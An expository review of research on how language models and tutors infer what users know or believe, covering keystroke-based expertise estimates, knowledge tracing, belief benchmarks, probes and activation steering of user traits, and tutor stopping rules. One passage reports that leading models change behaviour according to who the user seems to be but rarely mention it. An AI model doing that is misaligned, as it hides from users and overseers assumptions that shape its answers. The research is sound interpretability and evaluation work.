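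Another option is to measure how people type. Park and colleagues did this with students, on the theory that people type familiar terms faster and with fewer corrections. For each word, the software calculated how long the student held down each key, the gaps between keys, typing speed and the number of backspaces. GPT-4.1 then received these figures along with the question and estimated the student's expertise on a five-level scale from novice to expert. Students had rated their own expertise on the same scale before sending each of the 1,270 questions.

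In one case, a student who had chosen "expert" asked to be told everything about priority scheduling and multilevel queue scheduling. Given only the text, the model classified this as a novice's request for an overview. Given the typing data as well, it cited the student's quick, uncorrected typing of the technical terms and answered "expert".

| Method | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|
| Four earlier methods | 1.16 to 1.35 |
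| Always answering "novice" | 0.95 |
| Typing only | 0.79 |
| Text only | 0.49 |
| Text and typing | 0.40 |

Park and colleagues report a 66% reduction in error compared with the best earlier method. But all four earlier methods did worse than always answering "novice", which matches students' self-ratings on 651 of the 1,270 questions. Beating those methods is therefore weak evidence that the new one estimates expertise well.

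The new method's error of 0.40 is an improvement on the constant answer. However, the model also received ten other questions from the same student, each with the student's own rating. It was instructed to infer the student's usual level from these examples and normally stay within one level of it. Much of the accuracy may therefore come from the ratings the student had already given. The estimates were less accurate when the examples came from other students. Park and colleagues didn't test the natural baseline of repeating the student's most common rating in that subject.

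The benefit of the typing data is also uncertain because the text-only version had simpler instructions, without the steps for finding the student's usual level and staying close to it. The fuller instructions could account for some or all of the improvement from 0.49 to 0.40. A fair test would use the same instructions with and without the typing data, or replace the student's keystrokes with another student's.

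Typing patterns may not help much outside a laboratory, even if they help in one. Park and colleagues disabled pasting and had their students all work on lab computers. They acknowledge that tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment can also change how someone types. A user who pastes or dictates a question leaves no useful keystrokes.

### Treating a tutoring conversation as a test

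Tutoring conversations fall between tests and ordinary conversation, because the tutor often asks questions that have right answers. *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs* (Scarlatos, Baker and Lan, 2024) treated each tutor message as an exercise and each reply as an answer. GPT-4o marked each reply and labelled the mathematical skills it required. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, then learned to predict the next mark from the conversation so far.

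Marks on students' replies in conversation are less certain than marks on a normal exercise. GPT-4o's mark on the last student reply in each conversation was right 76% of the time. Many replies can't be marked because students ask for clarification, jump ahead to the final answer or request a different problem.

On 153 real conversations with Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, the new method reached an AUC of 0.66. BKT and DKT both scored about 0.53, barely above chance. The 623 marked replies were spread over 164 skills, far too few for them to learn each skill separately, whereas a language model can use the meaning of the tutor's question. The new method's ranking contained some information, but its yes-or-no predictions were only slightly more accurate than always predicting the more common outcome (58.0% versus 57.8%).

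The method did better with students simulated by GPT-3.5, where it also had far more training data. Its AUC was 0.77 and its accuracy was 68%, against 53% for the constant guess. Scarlatos and colleagues doubt that simulated students behave like real ones, so the AUC of 0.66 with real students is a better guide to what a tutor could expect.

One of the paper's examples shows why a good prediction isn't necessarily a good estimate of knowledge. A student has to find point Y on the line from X to Z, where XY is three times as long as YZ. Before the student's first reply, the model estimated their mastery of dividing a line segment in a given ratio at 0.62. After the student correctly calculated the length of the line, the tutor asked how to use it to find Y, and the estimate fell to 0.35.

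The student then divided the length by three instead of four, so the lower number was a good prediction. But a correct answer is no reason to think the student knew less. The model had most likely detected that the second question was harder, and its "mastery" figure reflected that difficulty as well as the student's knowledge.

Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, try to separate the two. Their version of Llama 3.1 8B produces one number for the student's ability, θ, and another for the difficulty of the tutor's next question, d:

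P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(θ − d))

Here α sets how strongly the gap between ability and difficulty affects the prediction. On real conversations from the mathematics platform Eedi, the AUC rose only from 0.649 to 0.653. The main benefit is that a teacher could read the ability and difficulty values separately.

That reading has the same identifiability problem. The prediction depends only on the difference between θ and d, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. The model estimates both numbers from the conversation so far, so they could even drift upwards together during a conversation without affecting the predictions. The students' marks alone can't determine how much of a change comes from the student and how much from the question.

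Huang and colleagues point out that estimated ability rises smoothly as students practise a skill, as theories of learning predict, but an estimate that simply rose with the number of messages would look the same. In their case study, the student answers four of five questions wrong while estimated ability climbs from 0.22 to 0.63. They attribute the rise to learning from the tutor's hints, but the tutor is still correcting the same mistake in its last message. Shuffling the earlier exchanges, as Kostanian and Beklaryan did with exercise records, would help show whether the rise reflects learning.

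The words in that conversation reveal more than the number does. The student has to choose the problem that matches a bar made of four boxes, with an arrow labelled 15 spanning three of them. When asked how far the 15 reaches, the student replies "All of the bar". The student has mistaken 15 for the whole bar rather than three quarters of it, a specific misconception that a tutor can correct directly.

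Older tutoring programs tried to make this kind of diagnosis. According to Scarlatos and colleagues' review, AutoTutor detected misconceptions by statistically comparing word meanings, and Why2-Atlas turned a student's explanation into a proof and looked for errors in it. Huang and colleagues list tracking misconceptions as future work. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of language-model tutors, applies two tests to what a tutor infers about a learner. Tracking misconceptions would help with the second, which is whether the inference is useful for instruction.

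### What users leave unsaid

Outside tutoring, researchers rarely have even uncertain marks to compare an estimate with. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected the missing information by asking people for their thoughts. In the study, 1,058 people chatted with one of 20 language models about tasks of their own choice and noted why they sent a message or what they thought of a reply. They wrote 10,174 notes, which the chatbot never received.

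GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 then tried to infer these thoughts from the conversations. Another language model scored how closely each guess matched the note on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means partial overlap. The average was 2.93 for users' reasons and 2.54 for their reactions. Gemini scored highest on both, with 3.02 and 2.87.

After receiving a three-day workout plan, a user asked for a five-day diet. Gemini inferred that the user was satisfied with the plan, but the user was annoyed because the reply had included nutrition advice and tips the user hadn't asked for. Another user said they had no microwave and asked for other meal ideas. GPT-5.4 inferred partial disappointment, but the user had noted that the previous answer was "really good".

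These errors were hard to avoid using the transcript alone. Across the dataset, users' notes revealed about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, while their follow-up messages revealed 450. Even a system that interpreted the messages perfectly would miss many unhappy users if it couldn't read the notes.

The low scores somewhat exaggerate the failure. One user, who was struggling to manage their time, added that people at home kept interrupting to ask for favours. Claude inferred that the user wanted advice on handling interruptions. It got the lowest possible score because the user had written in their note that they had remembered another problem and shared it "for better personalization", though both explanations are probably true. Writing notes may also change what people think during a conversation, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge.

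ThoughtTrace measures reasons and reactions, not knowledge, so it can't show how well these models would estimate expertise. But it uses newer models than the shopping, Slack, typing and tutoring studies, whose estimates all came from models released in 2025 or earlier. Models from late 2026 may infer more from the same words, but they can't detect a reaction that didn't affect what the user said.

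### Asking instead of guessing

When a message contains little evidence of what the user knows, an AI system can ask a diagnostic question, which people with different knowledge or beliefs will probably answer differently. In a good multiple-choice version, each wrong option matches a particular mistake. For example, in a problem where 15 is ¾ of a bar, a student who thinks that 15 is the whole bar will tend to choose "Calculate ¾ of 15" over the correct "¾ of □ = 15".

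Bayes' rule shows how much such a question can help. Suppose half the students who ask for help with this problem have that misconception. Students in either half are about equally likely to write a message such as "I don't get bar models", so the probability stays at about 50%. Suppose also that 80% of students with the misconception would choose "Calculate ¾ of 15", but only 10% of the others would. If a student chooses it, the probability of the misconception rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%.

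The same approach could work in an ordinary chat. If a shopper asks for "50x zoom", an assistant could ask whether they expect a photo taken with digital zoom to show more detail than one they crop afterwards. The answer would be better evidence of what the shopper knows than their use of the word "zoom" or their answer to "Are you an expert?" The assistant should also offer "I'm not sure" as an option, so that people who don't know have less reason to guess.

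Questions can frustrate users, though. One of Jin and colleagues' participants asked a chatbot for help with anxiety, and it ended every reply with a question. The participant eventually wrote, "Why do you always ask me questions instead of giving me solutions?" A question is worth asking only if the possible answers would lead to different help. If one short explanation would suit both a novice and an expert, the system doesn't need to determine the user's expertise.

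A system that doesn't ask users what they know should at least be able to return "not enough evidence" as a result separate from "novice" or "unknown". Neither RecQuest nor the Slack study allowed for this. With this option, a system combining evidence from different channels could leave its estimate unchanged when a channel provided no evidence, instead of lowering it.

If a system can decline to estimate a user's expertise, researchers would have to measure both how often it gives an estimate and how often those estimates are right. Suppose it labels 80 of 200 users and gets 60 right. It is 75% accurate on the 40% of users it labels, which may be more useful than 52% accuracy on everyone. Researchers should compare its accuracy on those 80 users with that of always guessing the same level, in case the system labeled only the easy ones. A conversation containing only a greeting is also a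 good test, because any answer other than "not enough evidence" must come from the system's assumptions about users in general.

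## Finding out what a language model takes its user to believe

A chatbot's answers suit some users better than others, even when nobody has asked it to estimate anything about them. Researchers studying what it has picked up about a user have to distinguish three tasks. The first is for the chatbot to acknowledge a belief the user states, as when the owner of a smart ring writes "I believe my heart rate was 20 last night". The second is for it to infer that belief when the owner only asks which cardiologist to call. The third is for researchers to read what the chatbot itself assumes about the owner, for example that they are elderly or know little about medicine. This is a separate problem because the assumption may be false.

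### Acknowledging a belief the user has stated

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that includes questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The options are yes, no and undeterminable, and the right answer is yes whether or not X is true. GPT-4o answered correctly for 98.2% of true beliefs but only 64.4% of false ones. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 covered 24 models and 13,000 questions, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*.

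A model loses the point if it answers "no" because X is false, so the test penalises correcting the user. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* wrongly reported this result as a failure to correct false beliefs.

The errors may therefore reflect a tendency to fact-check rather than an inability to represent false beliefs. In support of this, GPT-4o scored about 87% when a third person held the false belief.

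In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested the explanation directly on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. They used 500 true and 500 false statements from KaBLE and had another language model sort a sample of the written reasoning. About 43% of the responses checked whether the statement was true. On false statements, the responses that checked were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. For example, when a user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, Gemma 3 12B pointed out both historical errors and concluded that the answer was "no".

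They then added a sentence telling the models that their job was not fact-checking but answering the question about the user's stated belief. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for "I believe that X" in six of the models:

| Model | True beliefs | False beliefs | False beliefs, told not to fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 51 | 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 | 100 |
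| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92 | 35 | 87 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 85 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94 | 33 | 96 |

One sentence of instruction removed most of the problem, so these models can do the task. Without that instruction, newer models aren't reliably better than older ones. The 35B version of Qwen 3.5, a 2026 model, did far worse than the older Llama 3.3 70B. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

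The wording of the belief also affects accuracy. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy was higher for true beliefs than for false ones by 28 percentage points with "I believe" and by 50 with "I vaguely remember", but lower by 14 with "I seriously doubt". The five largest models did well with "I am 80% confident", but their accuracy on false beliefs fell by 18 to 48 points when the user was "100% confident". This is a problem for a tutor or a health chatbot, because misconceptions that users are sure of are especially important to record.

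One weakness of the design is that "yes" is correct for all 18 expressions that Nguyen and Salim tried. The instruction may have made the models more inclined to say yes, as well as less inclined to check facts. Rearranging the options ruled out a preference for the letter A, but not for the word "yes". Nguyen and Salim suggest that future work include questions such as "Do I not believe that X?", which would show whether the instruction makes the models more inclined to say yes.

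A separate experiment gives some evidence against simple yes-saying, at least in Llama 3.1 8B. Nguyen and Salim reduced how much the model drew on the statement while writing its answer. The share of false beliefs it acknowledged rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy at judging whether the false statements were true fell only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models showed little or no benefit.

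The habit of correcting users is often useful. The ring owner, for example, needs to hear that the reading is probably wrong. But a chatbot that takes notes for a doctor also has to record that the patient believes the reading, and an AI tutor can't address a student's misconception if it has substituted the correct answer for what the student believes.

### Inferring a belief the user has not stated

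*Beyond Words* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies "epistemic divergence", a gap between what a user believes about a situation and how it really is. In one case, a cook stirs Chinese sesame paste into boiling water to make hot pot and can't get it to dissolve. The cook never says the paste is a soup base, but turning up the heat and stirring harder make sense only for someone who believes it is.

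Ruan and colleagues describe the ideal inference with Bayes' rule:

P(belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief) × P(belief)

The last term is how common the misconception is among people with the same problem and goal. Suppose 30% of cooks with undissolved sesame paste think the paste is a soup base, and 60% of them would turn up the heat, compared with 10% of the others. If the user turns up the heat, the probability that they have the misconception rises from 30% to 72%, which is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07).

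Their benchmark, SynchToM, has 390 cases about software faults, personal preferences, teaching and cultural differences. They took the true situation and the user's background from existing datasets, and had a language model write the mistaken belief, the request and up to ten steps of behaviour. Eleven models then had to explain the belief, describe the user and solve the problem. One of the eleven, Qwen3-32B, also scored all the answers, including its own. GPT-5's scores out of 100 show how much the record of behaviour helped:

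| Area | Belief, no steps → ten steps | User's background | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 42 → 61 | 33 → 50 | 39 → 81 |
| Culture | 71 → 81 | 49 → 50 | 51 → 73 |
| Software | 68 → 70 | 51 → 60 | 40 → 69 |
| Education | 59 → 65 | 35 → 43 | 57 → 68 |

In the software cases, the solutions improved by 29 points while the explanations of the user's mistaken belief barely changed. The steps probably contain clues to the fault itself, which would help even a model that ignored the user's beliefs.

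Ruan and colleagues argue that an accurate estimate of a user's belief causes better solutions. When they gave three models the user's correct belief and background, the solutions improved, and when they gave them another user's belief and background, the solutions got worse. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a description of the mistake can give away the answer. For example, saying that the cook has mistaken sesame paste for a soup base largely explains what went wrong.

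The hot pot case shows why the belief matters. InternLM, one of the weaker models, accepted the plan and suggested egg yolks or cornstarch to make the paste mix with the water. GPT-5 explained that the paste is a dipping sauce.

Real users' beliefs may be harder to infer than those of these simulated users. Ruan and colleagues had a language model check every case, partly for whether the belief could be inferred from the behaviour, and rewrote or discarded cases that scored badly. The scores for belief explanations and solutions are also rough. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B gave the same score to 72% of the explanations but only half of the solutions, though their scores were usually within a point of each other.

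Tests with real people have mostly measured something slightly different from how well a model infers what its user believes. ThoughtTrace covered users' reasons and reactions, and in MedRedFlag the physicians themselves inferred the patients' mistaken assumptions from the text.

### Asking the model what it assumes

The simplest way to learn what a model assumes about a user is to ask it. "Assumes" here means that the model's internal state and answers fit one kind of user better than another, not that the model has thoughts about anyone.

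Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, had models list their most likely descriptions of a user, with a probability for each. One user asked which animal's head the Hindu god Ganesha has, and added, "I'm really not sure". Llama 3.1 8B gave a probability of 0.6 to a mythology enthusiast trying to recall the answer, 0.3 to a curious learner and 0.1 to someone who was mistaken. Its top guess was a knowledgeable user, even though the user had expressed doubt.

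To check the lists, Cheng and colleagues showed annotators the descriptions the model had ranked first, fifth and tenth for each of 90 messages. The annotators picked the top-ranked one more than 40% of the time for every model, against 33% by chance, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The annotators hadn't written the messages, so their choices measured how plausible a description was, not whether it was true.

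A model asked what it assumes about its user may refuse to guess, or may give a description that sounds reasonable but differs from the assumption that affects its answers. Researchers have therefore tried to read these assumptions from the model's internal state.

### How probes and steering work

A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises layer by layer. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property of the user from these numbers. To build a probe for whether the user went to college, a researcher would:

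1. Collect conversations with a label for each user, "college" or "no college".
2. Run each conversation through the language model and save the activations from one layer at a fixed point, such as the last word.
3. Fit a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum is high for college users and low for the others. The function σ then turns the sum into a probability:

   p = σ(w · x)

4. Test the probe on conversations that it wasn't fitted to.

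With only three activations, x might be (2, −1, 0.5) and the weights w might be (1, 0.5, −1). The weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which gives a 73% probability of college.

A good test score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports that Llama-3.2-3B's activations contained the user's age group, although the model was poor at stating it or acting on it.

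Steering tests whether the information affects the answers. The researcher adds a multiple N of some direction v to the activations while the model is writing:

x′ = x + Nv

In the example, subtracting the weights once (v = w and N = −1) changes the activations to (1, −1.5, 1.5). The weighted sum falls to −1.25 and the probability of college to 22%. If the model now explains things as it would to someone without a degree, the direction influences its behaviour. The result needs to be compared with the effect of random directions of the same size, because any large change to the activations can change an answer.

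### A dashboard for the user

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied both techniques to LLaMa2Chat-13B, which has 5,120 activations per word piece in each layer. They wanted probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Real conversations labeled with these traits were hard to find, so they generated 13,900 conversations by having language models play users with assigned traits. To read a trait, they appended the beginning of a sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the education of this user is", and took the activations at its last word.

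The best probes were 94% to 98% accurate on conversations held out from the same synthetic collection. The 96% figure for education is puzzling because GPT-4 could not conclusively determine a synthetic user's education unless the conversation stated it. The probe may have detected subtle evidence that GPT-4 missed, or it may have learned how a language model writes when told to play a college graduate.

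Viegas (2024), one of the dashboard's designers, noted in a talk that when a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe predicts that the user is wealthy, but it might only be reacting to the word "Rolls-Royce". A message such as "My boss owns a Rolls-Royce" would help test this.

To steer the model, Chen and colleagues fitted a second set of probes to the end of the user's last message. They asked 30 questions per trait and steered the model's answers to each in opposite directions, for example towards a college graduate and towards someone with little schooling. GPT-4 then judged which answer was meant for which user. It was right for all 30 education questions and for 93% to 100% of the questions on the other traits. Guessing would give 50%. Steering sometimes changed more than tone, in ways that could harm the user. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first offered direct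 and connecting flights, but after steering towards low socioeconomic status it said there were no direct flights.

The dashboard, called TalkTuner, showed the four traits beside the chat with a confidence percentage for each. A user who disagreed could pin a trait to another value, and steering then changed the next answer. Nineteen people tried it while asking for help with a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan.

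After six turns, the displayed age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, and eight of the 19 participants said they were surprised by the display or its accuracy. But a display that always showed "adult, college, female" would have been right about 86% of the time, because all the participants had at least a college degree, nearly all were clearly in the adult age group of 18 to 64, and 11 were women. The study therefore doesn't show that the probes could tell real users apart.

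Averaged over all turns, the display was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% of the time for women. There were only 8 men and 11 women, so the difference could be due to chance. Some women found the mistakes frustrating, and one got better answers after setting her gender to male.

A man who had given no information about his gender kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model was treating him as a woman. Although the probe's output didn't match his actual gender, it correctly detected the model's assumption, which is more useful for explaining the model's advice.

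*What Kind of User Are You?*, a later paper by the same group (Chen, Wu and colleagues), reports similar directions in several other open-weight chatbots.

### What the model's answers presuppose

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI research lab Transluce, builds this distinction into its method. It compares a reading with the model's "revealed belief", the user trait implied by the model's later answers. If a user asks where to renew a driver's licence and the model recommends an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan.

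To find the model's revealed belief about a user, Choi and colleagues added a follow-up question to the conversation, generated several answers and had another language model judge which trait each answer assumed. They then trained a decoder, a copy of the original model that receives the original's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. The decoder can answer "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" without a separate probe for nationality. They trained it on 74 kinds of trait and held back six others for testing.

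They also used PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had filled in a survey about themselves. For Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder matched users' actual gender 61% of the time and the model's revealed belief about their gender 73% of the time. When asked directly, the model gave the user's actual gender 56% of the time. The decoder also predicted the model's revealed belief better than a probe trained on users' actual gender did, so a probe trained on true labels isn't the best tool for finding out what the model assumes.

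Direct questions worked much worse with the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Its answers matched users' actual gender only 26% of the time when they were free-form and 6% when they were multiple choice, probably because the model often declined to guess. The decoder was right 47% of the time. If half of the users were women, always guessing "female" would be more accurate.

The follow-up question also affects which belief is revealed. When Choi and colleagues asked the 8B model to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whoever the user was. Only two requests gave usable results for gender, one for a Wikipedia-style summary of the user's life and one for an obituary. The researchers kept only conversations where both responses indicated the same gender. They found no suitable requests for the other traits or for the 70B model.

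Reading and steering also needed different decoders. A decoder given activations from a single middle layer read traits about as well as one given activations from every layer, but was much worse at changing the model's answers. How well a decoder reads traits is a poor predictor of how well it steers the model.

### Training a model to pass on its own assumptions

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, look for a small set of numbers that works for both reading and steering. They use 13 traits, including gender, education, income, trust in AI and whether the user wants the truth or confirmation. Belief Self-Distillation needs no information about the actual users, because the model supplies the labels:

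1. The model receives a conversation and multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user went to school only or also to university. Averaging over different wordings and orders of the options gives a probability for each answer.
2. A matrix A compresses the 4,096 activations h at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers, the user vector v = Ah.
3. A second copy of the model receives only the question, not the conversation. Another matrix, B, adds the user vector to its activations: h′ = h + Bv.
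4. Training adjusts A and B, but not the model, until the second copy gives nearly the same probabilities as the first.

The measure of disagreement in the last step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ b ln(b / b̂)

where b is the original probability of an answer, b̂ is the second copy's, and the sum runs over all the answers. If the original probabilities are 0.8 for university and 0.2 for school, and the second copy gives 0.5 to each, D is about 0.19. It falls to zero when they match. The second copy never receives the conversation, so everything it "knows" about the user has to pass through the 128 numbers.

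Holmov and colleagues then tested ordinary probes for reading what the model took its user to be. To steer the model, they used the average difference in its activations between two groups, such as users it took to be men and users it took to be women. A "flip" means that steering changed the model's multiple-choice answer about the user to the intended one.

| Model | Macro-F1, all activations | Macro-F1, user vector | Flips, all activations | Flips, user vector | Flips, random direction |
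|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 21% | 78% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.68 | 38% | 51% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 21% | 44% | 15% |

Compression made reading only slightly worse and steering much stronger, especially in Llama. The 78% is a best case because Holmov and colleagues chose, for each pair of values, the most effective steering strength at which the model still gave usable answers. They did the same for the alternatives, so the comparison is fair. However, steering was not very precise. In Llama, changing one trait also flipped the answers about the other 12 traits 37% of the time on average.

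They also tested whether probes trained on explicit cues carry over to conversations without them. The cues were statements such as "Hi! I don't have much money", followed by an unrelated task. All the scores are macro-F1, for which chance is about 0.34:

| Model | Trained on cues, tested on cues | Trained on cues, tested on conversations | Trained on conversations, tested on cues | Trained on conversations, tested on conversations |
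|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

A probe that is almost perfect on explicit statements can therefore be nearly useless when people don't describe themselves. This should worry anyone who relies on probes trained on artificial data, although Chen and colleagues' role-played conversations were more varied than one-line cues.

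The drop may overstate the problem, because the two tests define a correct answer differently. In the cue test, "low income" is correct because it is stated in the message. In the conversations, it is correct if the model answers "low" to the multiple-choice question. Labelling the cue messages by the model's answers too would make the comparison cleaner. The cue-trained probes also kept some ability to rank users, with an AUC of about 0.66 on conversations. "Natural conversation" describes the data only loosely, since just over half of the whole collection consisted of adversarial prompts.

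None of these scores measures whether the model is right about its users. Llama rated "university" the most likely education level for 94% of the conversations, but the users' actual education is unknown. A probe that reproduced all of Llama's answers about education would agree with it perfectly and repeat all its mistakes. In all three models, the average user vector decodes as a middle-income European man with no political leaning, which probably reflects the conversations in the collection.

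The probe's errors also combine with the model's. If a model is right about a yes-or-no trait for 60 of 100 users, and a probe reads the model's assumption correctly 90% of the time, the probe's reading will be right for roughly 58 users (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), provided the errors are independent. Measuring the model's own accuracy requires evidence from the users themselves, such as the product-knowledge test in RecQuest.

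A model's assumptions about its user can change what it does even when they are false. Holmov and colleagues found that whether a model refuses a harmful request depends partly on the intentions it attributes to the user. They also cite *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) as finding that leading models change their behaviour according to who the user seems to be but rarely mention it. Someone who questions such a model or reads its written reasoning could easily miss the assumption.

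These methods also detect only the traits that researchers chose in advance. Holmov and colleagues' list includes education and "reasoning complexity" but no specific facts or misconceptions. To find out whether a model infers that the ring's owner trusts the reading, a researcher would have to add that question, collect conversations in which the answer varies, and train on them.

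## Using the estimate to teach and explain

A tutor or chatbot can use its estimate of what a user knows to choose the next exercise, decide when to stop practice, set how much to explain and pick a misconception to correct. The estimate can be wrong in two directions, with different costs:

| Decision | Cost of wrongly concluding that the user knows it | Cost of wrongly concluding that the user doesn't |
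|---|---|---|
| Next exercise | The student fails for lack of an earlier skill | The student learns little from an easy exercise |
| When to stop practice | The student moves on without the skill, which later topics may need | The student repeats exercises for nothing |
| How much to explain | The answer skips a step the user needs | The user has to find the new part among familiar material |
| Which misconception to correct | The user keeps the false belief and may act on it | The user reads a correction of a mistake they never made |

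Overestimating what a user knows and underestimating it rarely do equal harm. If a chatbot wrongly assumes that the smart-ring owner knows the reading of 20 is an error, it may leave out the warning, and the owner may pay for a needless chest workup. If it wrongly assumes that the owner doesn't know, the owner reads one unnecessary sentence.

The costs also determine how sure a tutor should be before it stops practice. Let p be the probability that the student knows the skill, A the cost of stopping too early and B the cost of one unnecessary exercise. Stopping is the better choice when (1 − p)A is less than pB, which means

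p > A / (A + B)

If stopping too early means 19 minutes of catching up later and an unnecessary exercise wastes one minute, the threshold for stopping is 95%. For a skill that no later topic depends on, catching up might take only four minutes, and 80% would be enough. This simple calculation assumes that another exercise always helps a student who lacks the skill.

### Slow learners and shared parameters

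A 95% threshold protects students only if the 95% is accurate for them. Tutors usually fit one set of BKT parameters to all students, and Doroudi and Brunskill simulated what this does to slow learners. No simulated student knew the skill at the start, and the guess and slip rates were both 20%. Slow learners had a 5% chance of learning the skill at each exercise, and fast learners had 30%. BKT fitted to a mixed class gave a learning rate of about 10%, which was too high for the slow learners and too low for the fast ones.

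The same answers then mean different things depending on who gave them. The table shows the probability that a student knows the skill at the next exercise, calculated from the fitted parameters and from the true ones:

| Right answers in a row from the start | Shared parameters | True for slow learners | True for fast learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
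| 4 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

After four right answers, the tutor stops. About one in six slow learners with that record still don't know the skill and were guessing.

Few slow learners start with four lucky guesses, so the overall failure rate is lower. Doroudi and Brunskill ran 5,000 simulated students of each kind through several stopping rules. "Extra exercises" are those students did after they had learned the skill.

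| Stopping rule | Slow learners stopped without the skill | Fast learners stopped without the skill | Extra exercises, slow | Extra exercises, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT, shared parameters | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| BKT, true parameters for each group | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three right in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five right in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

Shared parameters are still much better than giving everyone the same number of exercises, which would take about 46 extra exercises per student to make the gap between the groups as small. But the gap can grow over a course. If a course has 20 skills and the failures are independent, about 68% of slow learners would miss at least one skill, compared with 6% of fast learners.

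Using the right parameters for each group nearly closes the gap, partly by giving fast learners less practice. A real tutor doesn't know in advance who learns slowly, so it would have to estimate that too. Raising the threshold for all learners is simpler but takes more time for all of them.

### Several right answers in a row

A streak rule needs no fitted parameters, and both students and teachers can understand it. Its weakness is the time it takes students who occasionally slip. If a student who knows the skill answers correctly with probability c, the average number of exercises needed for n right answers in a row is

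(c⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − c)

A student who already knows the skill but slips on 20% of exercises needs an average of 4.8 exercises to get three right in a row, 10.3 to get five and 42 to get ten. The first two averages are close to the numbers of extra exercises in the simulation.

The rule's reliability also depends on how easy it is to guess. A student who guesses right 20% of the time has a 0.8% chance of getting three particular answers in a row right. With the guess rate of 53% from Beck and Chang's example, the chance would be 15%, and a streak of three would be very weak evidence that the student knows the material. A fitted model is most useful when guess rates are high or differ a lot between questions. When students have to type their answers and rarely slip, a streak of four or five is probably good enough.

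A streak rule can even do better than a model based on the wrong theory of learning. When simulated students who improved gradually practiced until they got five answers right in a row, slow learners ended with a 67% chance of getting the next question right and fast learners with a 76% chance. When BKT with shared parameters decided when to stop, the chances were 49% and 60%. The streak rule required more practice, however, and slow learners still ended up behind. Doroudi and Brunskill also cite a Khan Academy analysis in which students who took longer to get ten in a row were more likely to get the next question wrong.

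Evidence from real students is less encouraging. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that required three right answers in a row in mathematics practice. More students reached three in a row, but the rule alone didn't improve scores on a delayed test. The best results came from building AI help into the same routine, but those were only marginally significant and mostly limited to material the students had practised.

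### Choosing the next exercise

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to isolating the value of a knowledge estimate. Students in ten Taipei high schools learned Python for five months with the same lessons and chatbot. The researchers randomised students individually. Half received practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, and an algorithm chose the difficulty for the other half.

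The algorithm works as follows:

1. It describes a student by a starting level, a ceiling and a learning speed, and keeps many possible combinations of the three, each with a probability.
2. After each problem, it updates those probabilities. The evidence includes a language model's count of the student's serious attempts and its rating of how productively the student used the chatbot.
3. It simulates many possible sequences of future problems, finds the one that should raise performance most, and assigns the first problem in it.

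Serious attempts matter because beginners rarely get a program right the first time. Ordinary Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT) would count a missing bracket as a wrong answer and might never classify a beginner as having mastered the skill.

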